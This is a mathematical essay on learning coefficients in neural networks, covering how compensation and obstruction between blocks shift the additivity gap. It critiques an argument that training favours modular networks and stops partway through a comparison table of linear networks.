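A block that can move freely on its own has a separate coefficient of 0, because its low-loss volume does not shrink with ε. The gap is the pair's joint coefficient minus the sum of the separate coefficients, and the additivity theorem shows that it is zero for independent blocks. In general, the low-loss volume of the pair is about ε^gap times the product of the separate volumes, ignoring constants and logarithms. At ε = 0.0001, the joint volume is about 100 times larger than that product if the gap is −1/2, and about 100 times smaller if the gap is +1/2.

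The gap can be positive or negative for the two-weight network that computes wux. Suppose the correct output is cx and the inputs have mean square 1, so the loss is (wu − c)².

| Correct output and weights | λ₁ (w alone) | λ₂ (u alone) | λ (both) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1, w = u = 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| c = 0, w = 1, u = 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| c = 0, w = u = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | +1/2 |

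The joint coefficient is 1/2 in every row, and only the separate coefficients change. At w = u = 1, the weights can compensate for each other, because raising one while lowering the other can keep the product at 1. Neither weight can change alone without changing the product. At w = u = 0, either weight can move, but only while the other stays at zero, so they obstruct each other. The sign of the gap therefore depends on the data and the current weights as well as on the architecture.

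### Compensation

The network wux is the smallest example of one part feeding another. Wider connections between parts allow more ways for a change in one part to compensate for a change in the other. Suppose a linear network passes N inputs through h hidden units to M outputs, using weight matrices W₁ and W₂. The output depends only on the product W₂W₁, so it stays the same if W₁ is replaced by CW₁ and W₂ by W₂C⁻¹, for any invertible h×h matrix C. If both matrices have rank h and the inputs vary in every direction, changing either matrix alone changes the output. The separate coefficients are then hN/2 and hM/2. Aoyagi's exact formula for linear networks gives h(M + N − h)/2 for the pair, so the gap is −h²/2.

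The same freedom exists in a transformer's attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. As Bushnaq and colleagues note, a head's value and output matrices affect the network only through their product. If the head has an internal width of 64 and no other redundancy, the gap between these two matrices is −64²/2 = −2,048.

A layer of h ReLU neurons allows less compensation, because in general each neuron can only be rescaled separately. That gives h free directions and a gap of −h/2. Neurons that fire on exactly the same inputs can also be mixed with one another, so Bushnaq and colleagues count p² free directions, rather than p, for a group of p such neurons.

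Fixing what the hidden units represent removes this freedom. A concept bottleneck does this by training hidden units to match given labels, such as whether a bird in a photograph has a red wing. *Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure* (2023) shows that this makes a three-layer linear network identifiable, meaning that different parameters give different predictions. In the two-weight network, adding a penalty for the hidden value gives the loss (wu − 1)² + (w − 1)². Its joint coefficient at w = u = 1 is 1, which equals the sum of the separate coefficients. Bushnaq and colleagues analyse modules with a constrained loss that similarly fixes the values passed between them.

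Parts that add their outputs together can also compensate, even if neither feeds the other. Suppose two linear units, each with its own bias, contribute wx₁ + b₁ and ux₂ + b₂ to one output, whose correct value is zero. If the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the loss is

w² + u² + (b₁ + b₂)².

Each unit alone has two ordinary parameters and a coefficient of 1. Two units together have λ = 3/2, because only the sum of their biases matters, so the gap is −1/2. With k such units, the joint coefficient is (k + 1)/2 and the separate coefficients add to k, so the shortfall grows to (k − 1)/2.

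Compensation can lower the coefficient even when it is inexact. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (Kurumadani, 2024) analyses a model that mixes two binomial distributions. In the version with equal mixing, each observation is the number of successes in two trials. The success probability is ½ + θ₁ for half of the observations and ½ + θ₂ for the rest, while the true probability is always ½. Varying θ₁ or θ₂ alone gives a coefficient of 1/2. If one rises by θ and the other falls by θ, the average number of successes stays the same, but the probability of two successes rises by θ². The loss then grows only as θ⁴, so this direction contributes 1/4 instead of 1/2. The joint coefficient is 3/4, while the separate coefficients sum to 1, so the gap is −1/4.

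### The gap for quadratic losses

For a purely quadratic loss, the gap is never positive, and it has a simple formula. Collect the displacements of both blocks from the minimum in one vector z and write K = zᵀHz, where

H = [ A  B ; Bᵀ  D ].

The matrix A describes the first block alone, and D describes the second alone. The coefficients are λ = ½ rank H, λ₁ = ½ rank A and λ₂ = ½ rank D.

Because K is never negative, H is positive semidefinite, so it can be written as JᵀJ for some matrix J. Split the columns of J into J₁ for the first block and J₂ for the second. Then A = J₁ᵀJ₁ and D = J₂ᵀJ₂, and these matrices have the same ranks as J₁ and J₂. The rank of J is the dimension of the space that all its columns span. Adding the ranks of J₁ and J₂ counts any overlap between their column spaces twice. If the overlap has dimension r, then

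rank H = rank A + rank D − r, and gap = −r/2.

For squared error, each column of J lists how the network's outputs on all the data change with one parameter. So r is the number of independent output changes that both blocks can make, each on its own. In the example with biases, both units can add a constant to the output, so r = 1. In the linear network with h hidden units, r = h².

The same formula holds if suitable changes of coordinates make the loss quadratic for each block and for the pair, with any remaining coordinates free. A positive gap can therefore arise only from terms beyond second order, so comparing Hessian ranks can detect compensation but not obstruction.

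### Two tanh neurons

The Hessian is also no help with the network

a₁ tanh(b₁x) + a₂ tanh(b₂x)

when the correct output is zero and all four weights are zero. Each neuron alone has a loss within constant factors of a²b², so its coefficient is 1/2. The sum is 1, but the joint coefficient is only 2/3, which gives a gap of −1/3.

The reason is easiest to see at a nearby point where the output weights a₁ and a₂ are not zero. For small b, tanh(bx) is approximately bx − b³x³/3. If b₁ and b₂ change so that a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ stays at zero, the linear terms cancel. Unless a₁ and a₂ have the same size, a cubic term remains, and its contribution to the loss grows as b⁶. This direction adds 1/6 to the coefficient, and the direction in which the linear terms don't cancel adds the usual 1/2, for a total of 2/3.

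To show that the coefficient at the origin is not lower still, write

g₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ and g₂ = a₁b₁³ + a₂b₂³.

The output of the two neurons is g₁x − g₂x³/3 + …, and the coefficient of x⁵ is proportional to

a₁b₁⁵ + a₂b₂⁵ = (b₁² + b₂²)g₂ − b₁²b₂²g₁.

Higher terms follow the same pattern. Near the origin they are all small combinations of g₁ and g₂, so they add no new conditions. Provided that x and x³ are not proportional to each other on the data, the loss is within constant factors of g₁² + g₂². By Lin's result that the threshold of an ideal does not depend on its generators, g₂ can be replaced by g₂ − b₁²g₁. This leaves

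(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)² + a₂²b₂²(b₂² − b₁²)².

The next step is a blow-up, a change of variables that separates the size of a vector from its direction. By symmetry, it is enough to consider |b₂| ≤ |b₁|. Set b₂ = tb₁ and s = a₁ + ta₂. This multiplies the volume element by |b₁|, and the loss becomes

b₁²s² + b₁⁶q², where q = a₂t(t² − 1).

Where |s| ≤ b₁², set s = b₁²r. This contributes a further factor of b₁² to the volume element, so the loss and its weight are

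b₁⁶(r² + q²) and |b₁|³.

Lin gives the coefficient of b^κ with weight |b|^τ as (τ + 1)/κ, which here is (3 + 1)/6 = 2/3. The factor r² + q² has coefficient 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, including near t = 0 and t = ±1, where q vanishes. The product has the smaller of the two coefficients, 2/3.

The term b₁²s² dominates where |s| > b₁², because q is small near the origin. Integrating |b₁|(b₁²s²)^(−z) over |b₁| < √|s| gives a constant times |s|^(1−3z). The integral of this over s first becomes infinite at z = 2/3, the same value as before, so λ = 2/3 and m = 1.

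This agrees with Aoyagi and Watanabe's formula for a network with one input, one output and H tanh neurons, when the correct output is zero:

λ = (H + i² + i)/(4i + 2), where i is the integer part of √H.

For H = 2, i = 1 and the formula gives 4/6. The formula is a special case of a theorem that Aoyagi proves for networks with any number of outputs in *Log canonical threshold of Vandermonde matrix type singularities and learning theory* (2008). When H is a perfect square, λ is √H/2. So 100 neurons have a joint coefficient of 5, although their separate coefficients add up to 50.

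Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, describes a way to calculate such numbers as purchases from a fixed budget. For these networks, each neuron's input weight adds one unit of money to the budget. One item is for sale for each power of x in the activation function's series, and its price is the exponent, so the prices for tanh are 1, 3, 5 and so on. The buyer takes the cheapest items first, can buy a fraction of an item, and ends up with 2λ items.

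A single tanh neuron has capacity 1, which is enough for the item of size 1, so 2λ = 1. Two neurons considered separately each cover one such item, for a total of 2λ = 2. Considered together, they have capacity 2 but only one item of size 1. The remaining unit of capacity covers a third of the item of size 3, which gives 2λ = 4/3. In general, the rule gives an upper bound, but it matches Aoyagi's exact values for networks of this kind.

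The gap depends on which powers of x appear in the activation function's Taylor series. For eˣ − 1, the powers are 1, 2, 3 and so on, so two neurons have λ = 3/4 and a gap of −1/4. For linear neurons, the only power is 1, so λ = 1/2 and the gap is −1/2. Linear neurons compensate for each other most because they all compute the same function of x up to scale, whatever their nonzero input weights.

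Neurons can share an input and an output without compensating for each other. Aoyagi's 2008 paper also proves that the local coefficient of a tanh network is a sum over groups of neurons whose input weights agree up to sign. Suppose two neurons exactly reproduce tanh(x) + tanh(2x). They belong to different groups and each has a coefficient of 1, so the joint coefficient is 2. If instead the correct output is zero and the neurons compute tanh(x) and −tanh(x), each still has a coefficient of 1 when the other is fixed. But the other neuron can now cancel any change in the first, so the joint coefficient is also 1 and the gap is −1.

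### Obstruction

Obstruction occurs when one block can move freely only while the other stays fixed. At the origin, the loss w₁²w₂² has a gap of +1/2, as in the last row of the table, and w₁²w₂⁴ has a gap of +1/4.

Bushnaq and colleagues call free directions interacting if moving along one affects whether another remains free. They say that, for a given set of free directions, the effective parameter count is lowest when the directions do not interact. Their account covers cases where moving along one direction stops another from being free, but it leaves out directions that are free only when both blocks move. The loss (wu − 1)² has such a direction at w = u = 1, where changing either weight alone increases the loss.

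Gates can produce obstruction. Suppose part of a network multiplies a signal h(x; u) by a gate g(w), and the correct value of the product is zero. The loss is then g(w)² times the mean square of h. When the gate and the signal are both zero, changing either one alone leaves the loss at zero, but changing both raises it. The separate coefficients are therefore 0, while the joint coefficient is, by the product rule, the smaller of the two factors' coefficients. With one ordinary parameter in the gate and ten in the signal, the joint coefficient is 1/2.

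If the gate is open while the signal is zero, changing the gate still has no effect and changing the signal has its usual effect, so the gap is zero. If both the gate and the signal are nonzero, and the correct output is their product, raising one compensates for lowering the other. The three rows of the table at the start of this section are the simplest examples of these cases.

A gate that depends on the input causes no obstruction if the gate and the signal are never active on the same example. A ReLU neuron whose input stays well below zero on all the data also causes none. Small changes to its incoming weights do not activate it, so both its incoming and outgoing weights remain free. Aoyagi's 2025 paper removes such neurons before calculating the coefficient. A tanh neuron with all its weights at zero is also inactive, but changing both its incoming and outgoing weights activates it,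 and the gap between these two sets of weights is +1/2.

The sign of the gap also depends on how one divides the network. At the origin, the two tanh neurons have a gap of −1/3 if each neuron is a block. If the input weights form one block and the output weights another, either block can vary freely while the other is zero, so the separate coefficients are 0 and the gap is +2/3.

### Bounds on the gap

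Write K₁(w) = K(w, u*) and K₂(u) = K(w*, u) for the separate losses. Since K₁ + K₂ has coefficient λ₁ + λ₂, the comparison principle implies that the gap is not positive if

K ≤ C(K₁ + K₂)

near the point in question. Likewise, it is not negative if K ≥ c(K₁ + K₂) for some positive c. For example, the loss

w₁² + u₁² + w₂²u₂²

is at least w₁² + u₁², the sum of its separate losses. Its joint coefficient is 3/2, compared with 1/2 + 1/2, so the gap is +1/2.

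If the network fits the correct outputs exactly, parts that add into one output satisfy the upper bound with C = 2, as the previous section showed. Such parts may compensate for each other, but the gap cannot be positive.

An exact fit is necessary for this argument. Consider a network with three outputs, to which one part contributes (cos w, sin w, 0) and another (cos u, 0, sin u). If the correct output is (1, 0, 0), the squared error is

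1 + 2(1 − cos w)(1 − cos u).

The loss has a minimum of 1, and near w = u = 0 it exceeds that minimum by approximately w²u²/2. The gap is +1/2, even though the blocks' outputs add. With the behavioural loss, the fit is always exact. That loss is approximately w² + u² near the same point, and the gap is zero.

There is also a limit on how much two blocks can obstruct each other. Suppose u contains d₂ parameters. Because K is smooth and never negative, its square root cannot change faster than in proportion to the distance that u moves. Hence, near the minimum,

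√K(w, u) ≤ √K₁(w) + C‖u − u*‖.

Squaring gives K ≤ 2K₁(w) + 2C²‖u − u*‖². The right-hand side is a separated loss with coefficient λ₁ + d₂/2, so λ ≤ λ₁ + d₂/2 and

gap ≤ d₂/2 − λ₂.

The same bound holds with the blocks exchanged. The quantity d₂/2 − λ₂ is the amount by which redundancy lowers the second block's coefficient below that of d₂ ordinary parameters. A positive gap therefore requires redundancy in both blocks and cannot exceed the smaller of the two blocks' reductions. If w is completely free while u is fixed, λ₁ = 0 and the bound becomes λ ≤ d₂/2, a result of Watanabe that Kurumadani's 2024 paper uses.

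Compensation can even make the joint coefficient smaller than that of one block alone. Suppose a network outputs w₁² + w₂² + w₃² − u² and the correct output is zero. With u fixed at zero, the loss is the fourth power of the distance of (w₁, w₂, w₃) from the origin, so λ₁ = 3/4. With the w parameters fixed at zero, the loss is u⁴, so λ₂ = 1/4. When all four parameters vary, the loss is zero on a cone, and near a typical point of the cone it behaves like the square of one coordinate. The joint coefficient is 1/2, so allowing u to vary lowers the coefficient from 3/4 to 1/2 even though it adds a parameter.

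Compensation and obstruction can also cancel. In the loss

(w₁ + u₁)² + w₂²u₂²,

let one block contain w₁ and w₂ and the other u₁ and u₂. Each block alone has a coefficient of 1/2 at the origin. Together, the first term contributes 1/2 and the second another 1/2, so the gap is zero. The blocks are nevertheless not independent: w₁ and u₁ compensate for each other, while w₂ and u₂ obstruct each other. Independence implies a gap of zero, but a gap of zero does not imply independence.

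## The argument that modular networks are more degenerate

Additivity alone gives no reason to expect modular networks to be more degenerate than others, because interaction between two parts of a network can either raise or lower the learning coefficient. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that modular networks do tend to be more degenerate, because connected modules restrict each other's freedom. Their argument grew out of earlier work on why evolution and gradient descent might produce modular systems.

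### Broad optima and modular systems

johnswentworth (2021), in *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*, suggested that evolution and neural network training mostly find broad optima, where small changes to the parameters cost little performance. If every setting near an optimum performed badly, a process that moves in small steps would have no way to reach it.

On this view, broad optima should be modular because a module affects the rest of a system only through an interface, such as the few signals it sends out. If the module has more parameters than its interface has dimensions, there should be many ways to change its parameters without changing those signals.

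This count overestimates the degeneracy of a neural network, because a module has to produce the right output on every input. A module that outputs w₁x₁ + … + w_px_p has p parameters and a one-dimensional interface. But if the inputs vary in every direction, any change to the weights changes the output on some of them, so λ is p/2, the value for p parameters with no degeneracy. The count would also apply to an undivided network, whose interior can change while its final output stays the same. Dividing the network into modules adds the requirement that the signals between them stay the same too.

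johnswentworth also gave an argument from the Hessian. For two parameters, its determinant is the product of the two curvatures minus the square of the interaction term. Interaction therefore makes the determinant smaller, and johnswentworth took this to mean that the optimum is narrower. In fact it is broader. The loss w² + u² + 2cwu has a low-loss region of area πε/√(1 − c²), which at c = 0.99 is about seven times the area at c = 0. In general, the volume of a quadratic basin is inversely proportional to the square root of the determinant. By Fischer's inequality, interaction between two blocks can only reduce the determinant if the curvature within each block stays fixed.

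In 2022, John Wentworth mentored a project on modularity at AI Safety Camp, a research programme. CallumMcDougall (2022), in *Selection Theorems*, says the project was about how to measure modularity and which factors select for it. The team, Lucius Bushnaq, Callum McDougall and Avery Griffin, expected modular solutions to a task to lie, on average, in broader minima than non-modular ones. They reported, without giving figures, that early experiments seemed to support this. The experiments used small networks that recognise patterns on a tiny simulated retina, and the team asked others to replicate them.

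That summer the team worked out what makes a minimum broad, to second order. For a network that fits its data perfectly, CallumMcDougall, Avery and Bushnaq (2022), in *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*, write the Hessian entry for parameters j and k as a constant times

Σ_x (∂f/∂θ_j)(∂f/∂θ_k).

In this paper, a network's features are the derivatives of its output with respect to its parameters. A network that computes θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂ cos x, for example, has the features 1, x and cos x. If one feature is a linear combination of the others on the training data, the Hessian is zero along some direction. This would happen in the example if every training input were a multiple of 2π, because cos x would always equal 1 and a change in θ₀ could cancel a change in θ₂. A network's minimum is broader when it has fewer independent features and when those features are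 smaller.

This result does not favour modules. To second order, as the previous section showed, a change in one block can compensate for a change in another, but interaction between blocks cannot remove freedom. CallumMcDougall and colleagues did not claim that the result favours modules, and Bushnaq told a reader that they were far from being able to make concrete claims about what training selects. An argument that interaction reduces freedom has to go beyond the Hessian, as the 2024 paper does by using the learning coefficient.

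### The argument in four steps

Bushnaq and colleagues reason as follows:

1. Free directions in modules that do not interact cannot block each other.
2. Free directions in modules that do interact can block each other.
3. So, all else equal, a network whose modules interact less has more freedom in total and a lower learning coefficient.
4. Training favours parameter settings with a low learning coefficient.

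"Modularity and the additivity of learning coefficients in neural networks" concludes that training is biased towards modular networks, but does not claim that every modular network has a lower learning coefficient than every non-modular one. It says the argument could fail if modularity raises the effective parameter count for some other reason, or if real networks have no modular solutions with low loss.

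The inference to less interaction and a lower coefficient needs more than the possibility of blocking. Define the free parameter count N_free of a block with d parameters and learning coefficient λ as d − 2λ. For two blocks that vary together,

N_free(both) = N_free(first alone) + N_free(second alone) − 2 · gap.

Blocking therefore reduces the total and compensation increases it. Bushnaq and colleagues leave out the free directions along which both modules have to move. With the separate coefficients held fixed, removing an interaction lowers λ only if the blocking outweighs the compensation.

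The paper gives no argument that the gap is usually positive. Its example of interacting free directions is the cross w₁²w₂², where the gap is +1/2. The scalar chain wux with a nonzero correct output is just as simple an example of interaction, and its gap is −1/2.

### Modules without links

The model network in the 2024 argument has two modules side by side. Each module takes a different part of the input, and the network's output is a list of both modules' outputs. If we assign every activation to one of the modules, the parameters θ₁ act within module 1, θ₂ act within module 2, and the link parameters θ₁₂ connect activations in different modules. In the street-scene network, θ₁₂ would carry any signals between the colour module and the distance module.

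Suppose the links are all zero in the trained network and stay at zero. The behavioural loss is L₁(θ₁) + L₂(θ₂), where L₁ and L₂ are the errors in the two modules' outputs. The modules' learning coefficients add by the additivity theorem, and their free parameter counts also add.

The theorem confirms that unconnected modules cannot raise λ by blocking each other's free directions. It also implies that they cannot lower λ by compensating for each other.

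### The constrained loss

Suppose module 1 also sends signals to module 2. The activations that carry them are the mediating variables v₁, …, v_m, and the links stay fixed at their trained values. In the street-scene network, the colour module might estimate the scene's brightness, and the distance module might use that estimate.

A change that was harmless inside module 1 may now alter some v_i and disturb module 2. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore look for free directions that leave every mediating variable unchanged, as well as module 1's own outputs. They add a penalty to the loss of module 1:

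L_C(θ₁) = L₁(θ₁) + (1/n) Σ_x Σ_i (v_i(θ₁, x) − v_i(θ₁*, x))²,

where θ₁* is the trained setting. They call this the constrained loss. Some of the freedom within module 1 can survive the constraint, such as compensation between two weights that affect a mediating variable only through their product.

Write λ_C for the learning coefficient of L_C. Since L_C is at least L₁, λ_C is at least the coefficient of L₁, and each further mediating variable can only raise it or leave it unchanged. Let L₂(θ₂) be the error in module 2's outputs when it receives the trained values of the mediating variables, and let λ₂ be the coefficient of L₂. Bushnaq and colleagues state that, with the links fixed, the effective parameter count of the two modules together equals 2(λ_C + λ₂). In general this is only an upper bound. The correct statement is

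λ ≤ λ_C + λ₂.

To prove it, take any setting (θ₁, θ₂) near the trained one and reach it in two steps. First change θ₂ while the mediating variables keep their trained values. By definition, the root-mean-square error in module 2's outputs is then √L₂. Next let the mediating variables change, and let D be their mean squared change, so that L_C = L₁ + D. Near the trained setting, the outputs of module 2 change at most in proportion to its inputs, so this step adds at most C√D to the root-mean-square error, for some constant C. The squared error in module 2's outputs is therefore at most

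(√L₂ + C√D)² ≤ 2L₂ + 2C²D.

Adding the error L₁ in module 1's own outputs gives a bound on the behavioural loss K of the whole network:

K ≤ L₁ + 2C²D + 2L₂ ≤ C′(L_C + L₂),

where C′ is the larger of 2 and 2C². The right-hand side is a constant times a separated loss with coefficient λ_C + λ₂, so the comparison principle proves the bound. For links that run in both directions, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest constraining module 2 as well. The same two-step comparison, applied layer by layer, then gives the corresponding bound.

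The scalar chain shows that the inequality can be strict. Module 1 computes wx, a link of fixed weight 1 passes this to module 2, and module 2 multiplies it by u. The inputs have mean square 1. Module 1 has no outputs of its own, so L_C contains only the penalty on the signal wx.

| Correct output and trained weights | λ_C | λ₂ | λ_C + λ₂ | Joint λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, with w = u = 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
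| 0, with w = 1 and u = 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0, with w = u = 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

At w = u = 1, the constrained loss is (w − 1)² and the loss of module 2 is (u − 1)², so the claimed equality gives an effective parameter count of 2. The actual loss is (wu − 1)², which has a count of 1. Raising w and lowering u so that wu stays at 1 doesn't change the network's output, but the constrained loss excludes this free direction because it changes the signal between the modules.

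At w = 1 and u = 0, module 2 does not use the signal, so holding the signal fixed was unnecessary. The constraint is necessary only when both weights are zero, and so obstruct each other. The bound is exact in this case, which is the one Bushnaq and colleagues had in mind.

The discrepancy can be large when modules exchange many signals. In the previous section's linear network with h hidden units, λ_C + λ₂ exceeds the joint coefficient by h²/2. There are h mediating variables, so the error grows quadratically in their number.

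Equality does hold if the mediating variables are themselves outputs of the network. The behavioural loss then includes D, so a change in module 2's input raises the loss even if module 2 compensates for it. The same two steps in reverse give L₂ ≤ 2K + 2C²D, and K is within constant factors of L_C + L₂.

The bound also depends on where we draw the boundary between the modules. Suppose the gate from the previous section has one ordinary parameter, the signal it multiplies has ten, and both gate and signal are zero. If the multiplication belongs to the signal's module, the gate is the mediating variable, and λ_C + λ₂ is 1/2, the exact joint coefficient. If it belongs to the gate's module, the signal is the mediating variable, and λ_C + λ₂ is 5.

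The constrained loss gives a minimum for the freedom of two connected modules. Adding mediating variables lowers this minimum, but the actual freedom need not fall. Showing that connections raise λ would require a lower bound on λ that increases with the number of connections.

### Letting the links vary

The argument so far holds the links fixed. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that varying them might create more free directions, which could interact with those inside the modules. They have not analysed this, so they say they "cannot confidently conclude" that more separated modules reliably have a lower effective parameter count. But they know of no compelling reason why non-modular networks should have an offsetting advantage.

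The omission covers a large share of the parameters. If we divide a fully connected network into equal modules, links make up half of the weights between successive layers when there are two modules, and 90 percent when there are ten.

A learner that can adjust all the weights responds to the coefficient of the full loss, in which the links vary too. A link that is zero still has to stay near zero if moving it would change the output, so it costs as much as any other weight. Take a network with two outputs, ax₁ + bx₂ and cx₁ + dx₂, and independent inputs of mean 0 and variance 1. If the correct outputs are x₁ and x₂, the network consists of two separate modules, with one weight each, and the links b and c are zero. With the links fixed, λ is 1. When all four weights vary, the loss is

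(a − 1)² + b² + c² + (d − 1)²,

and λ is 2. If the correct outputs are instead x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, every output depends on every input, and λ is again 2. The absence of links gives the first network no advantage.

Links can also remove freedom that a module appeared to have. Suppose module 2 contains a linear unit whose only input is a link of weight b from module 1, and whose outgoing weight is a. If b is fixed at zero, the unit is inactive, so a is free and contributes nothing to λ. If b can also vary, the loss near a = b = 0 contains a term proportional to a²b², and the two weights together contribute 1/2.

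Allowing ℓ link parameters to vary raises the coefficient by at most ℓ/2, by the bound on obstruction from the previous section. Varying the links may also lower the coefficient, because it can give the modules new ways to compensate for each other. The analysis with fixed links doesn't determine which effect is larger, or which non-modular network to use for comparison. Answering the second question requires models whose coefficients can be computed exactly.

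### From a lower coefficient to a preference for modules

Even if modular solutions did have lower learning coefficients, a learner might not find them. The preference for low λ has been proved for Bayesian learning with enough data, but whether it holds for gradient descent is an open question.

The argument also switches between two losses. Bushnaq and colleagues compute the coefficient of the behavioural loss, but a Bayesian posterior depends on the training loss. The two losses agree if the network fits its targets exactly and the training loss is squared error. Otherwise, interaction can affect them differently. For example, in the previous section's network with outputs built from sines and cosines, the additivity gap was +1/2 for the training loss and zero for the behavioural loss.

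Bushnaq and colleagues also mention that real loss landscapes may contain many more non-modular solutions than modular ones. This could outweigh a difference in λ until the dataset is very large. Suppose both groups of solutions reach the same loss, the modular group's λ is lower by δ, and the constant factor in the low-loss volume is R times larger for the non-modular group. Ignoring logarithms, the modular group has the larger share of the posterior only once n^δ exceeds R, where n is the number of training examples. If δ is 1/2 and R is a million, that takes more than 10¹² examples.

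Finding modules in trained networks would not confirm the argument either, since modules could have other causes. Bushnaq and colleagues cite work by Daniel Filan and others, who found that image-recognition networks had more modular weights than comparable random networks. They also cite two explanations from research on biological evolution that do not depend on degeneracy. One is that connections use resources, so selection removes those that are not needed. The other is that environments change one part at a time, and a modular system can adapt by changing one module.

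### Weak links

In a real network, a link can have any strength, so Bushnaq and colleagues ask whether two weak links between a pair of modules remove more or less freedom than one strong link. They find that this depends on the loss cutoff ε.

Let each mediating variable v_i reach module 2 through a single link of weight w_i. If a change in module 1 shifts v_i by Δv_i, the output of module 2 changes roughly in proportion to w_iΔv_i, and the loss rises in proportion to its square. They accordingly weight each term of the constrained loss:

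L_C(θ₁) = L₁(θ₁) + Σ_i w_i² · (mean square of Δv_i).

Every term is nonnegative, so if the total is at most ε, each term is too. The mean square of Δv_i is therefore at most ε/w_i². A link of weight w_i constrains module 1 as a link of weight 1 would at the larger cutoff ε/w_i². If w_i is √ε or less, this cutoff is at least 1, and the paper treats the link as absent.

Next they assume that the links act independently and that each link of weight 1 would remove the same number γ̃ of free parameters. Removing γ̃ free parameters multiplies the low-loss volume by about ε^(γ̃/2), because each ordinary parameter contributes a factor of √ε. For a link of weight w, we replace ε with ε/w², which gives (ε/w²)^(γ̃/2). Setting this equal to ε^(γ/2) and taking logarithms gives the number γ of free parameters that the link removes:

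γ = (1 − 2 log w / log ε) γ̃.

The formula gives γ = γ̃ for w = 1 and γ = 0 for w = √ε. It can also be written as

γ = γ̃ · log(w/√ε) / log(1/√ε),

so the cost of a link is proportional to log(w/√ε), and the costs of separate links add.

At ε = 10⁻⁴, √ε is 0.01, so a link of weight 0.1 is 10 times this threshold and a link of weight 1 is 100 times. Since log 100 is twice log 10, two links of weight 0.1 contribute as much as one link of weight 1. If we added the squares of the weights instead, the two weak links would contribute only 0.02, compared with 1 for the strong one.

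The comparison depends on the cutoff. At ε = 0.01, a link of weight 0.1 is at the threshold, so it contributes nothing. At ε = 10⁻⁶, two such links contribute a third more than one link of weight 1.

### What the rule for link strength measures

Bushnaq and colleagues present γ as a change in the effective parameter count. They define that count as twice the slope of log V against log ε, but for a network with fixed weights, the change calculated from this slope is not γ.

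Consider a single parameter t, between −1 and 1, that shifts a mediating variable by t and has no other effect. With a link of weight w, the loss is w²t². The range of t with loss at most ε has length

V(ε) = 2√ε/w if w > √ε, and V(ε) = 2 otherwise.

For fixed w, the slope of log V against log ε is 1/2 when w is above √ε and 0 when w is below it. The effective parameter count therefore jumps from 0 to 1 as w passes √ε and stays there. At ε = 10⁻⁴, a link of weight 0.1 has a count of 1, whereas the logarithmic rule with γ̃ = 1 gives 1/2.

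The difference arises because Bushnaq and colleagues write the weight as w = ε^k and keep k fixed. Then V = 2ε^(1/2 − k), and twice the slope is 1 − 2k, which agrees with the rule. But keeping k fixed makes the link weaker as the cutoff shrinks, whereas a trained network has the same weights at every cutoff.

The rule measures the logarithm of the volume V. The link shortens the range of t from 2 to 2√ε/w, which lowers log V by log(w/√ε). Dividing this by log(1/√ε), the reduction for a link of weight 1, gives the rule. The result is the effective parameter count averaged over all cutoffs from ε to 1 on a logarithmic scale, rather than the count at ε.

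The example of weak and strong links shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose two parameters, each between −1 and 1, independently shift two mediating variables through links of weight 0.1. At ε = 10⁻⁴, the low-loss set is a disc of radius 0.1, which covers 0.8 percent of the square. With one parameter and one link of weight 1, the low-loss set covers 1 percent of the interval. The reductions in volume are nearly the same, as the rule predicts, but the effective parameter counts are 2 and 1.

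Log-volume at a cutoff of about 1/n is more relevant than its slope to an argument about what a Bayesian learner prefers after n examples. At n = 10,000, a link of weight 0.1 in this model reduces the posterior weight by a factor of about 10, and a link of weight 1 reduces it by a factor of about 100. The slope describes how these factors grow with more data.

The assumption that links act independently is harder to defend. If one parameter shifts two mediating variables by the same amount, the loss is (w₁² + w₂²)t², and the two links act as a single link of weight √(w₁² + w₂²). Two links of weight 0.1 then act as one link of weight 0.14. At ε = 10⁻⁴, the rule assigns that single link 58 percent of what it assigns to the pair. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that the constraints will rarely be fully independent and offer the rule only as a rough starting guess.

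### A score for finding modules

The rule suggests a way to look for modules in a trained network. Represent the network as a graph whose nodes are activations and whose edges are the interactions between them. For any division of the nodes into modules, compute

score = Σ log(w/√ε),

summed over the edges that run between different modules and have w > √ε. Bushnaq and colleagues propose searching for the division with the lowest score. If the circuits that carry out particular tasks in a network are modules in this sense, they say, the search could find them.

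The logarithm favours boundaries with few links over boundaries with many weak ones. Suppose that, at ε = 10⁻⁴, one division cuts a single link of weight 1 and another cuts three links of weight 0.1. The scores are 4.6 and 6.9, so the search would cut the single strong link. A method that added up the weights would cut the three weak links, whose total is 0.3.

The score is lowest when the whole network is a single module, because no edge then runs between modules and the sum is zero. A usable search would have to fix the number or size of the modules, or divide the score by some measure of how much a partition of that size would normally cut.

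The score also depends on the units of the activations. Doubling a ReLU neuron's output and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged, but lowers each outgoing link's contribution to the score by log 2 if the link stays above the threshold. Bushnaq and colleagues intend the score for networks first rewritten in the Interaction Basis, a set of coordinates for each layer that removes this ambiguity.

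Changing coordinates does not solve the problem of compensation, because the score still penalizes every link above the threshold, including links whose effects the receiving module could cancel by adjusting its own parameters. In the scalar chain with w = u = 1, cutting the link of weight 1 adds 4.6 to the score at ε = 10⁻⁴, as if the connection had removed a free parameter, even though the two weights have one more free direction together than they have separately.

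## Does block structure lower the coefficient in networks that can be solved exactly?

The argument for modular networks relies on the freedom inside each module, but an undivided network has internal freedom too. A commenter on the forum post *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* pointed out that the argument therefore lacks a step showing that two modules, each with n/2 parameters, together have more freedom than one network with n parameters.

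Parameter count alone is not enough to tell whether block structure lowers the coefficient. The three linear networks below all have eight parameters, and in each case the correct map has the highest rank the network can represent.

| Network | λ | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two modules, each with 1 input, 2 hidden units, 1 output | 1 | 6 |
| One network with 2 inputs, 2 hidden units, 2 outputs | 2 | 4 |
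| Two modules, each with 2 inputs, 1 hidden unit, 2 outputs | 3 | 2 |

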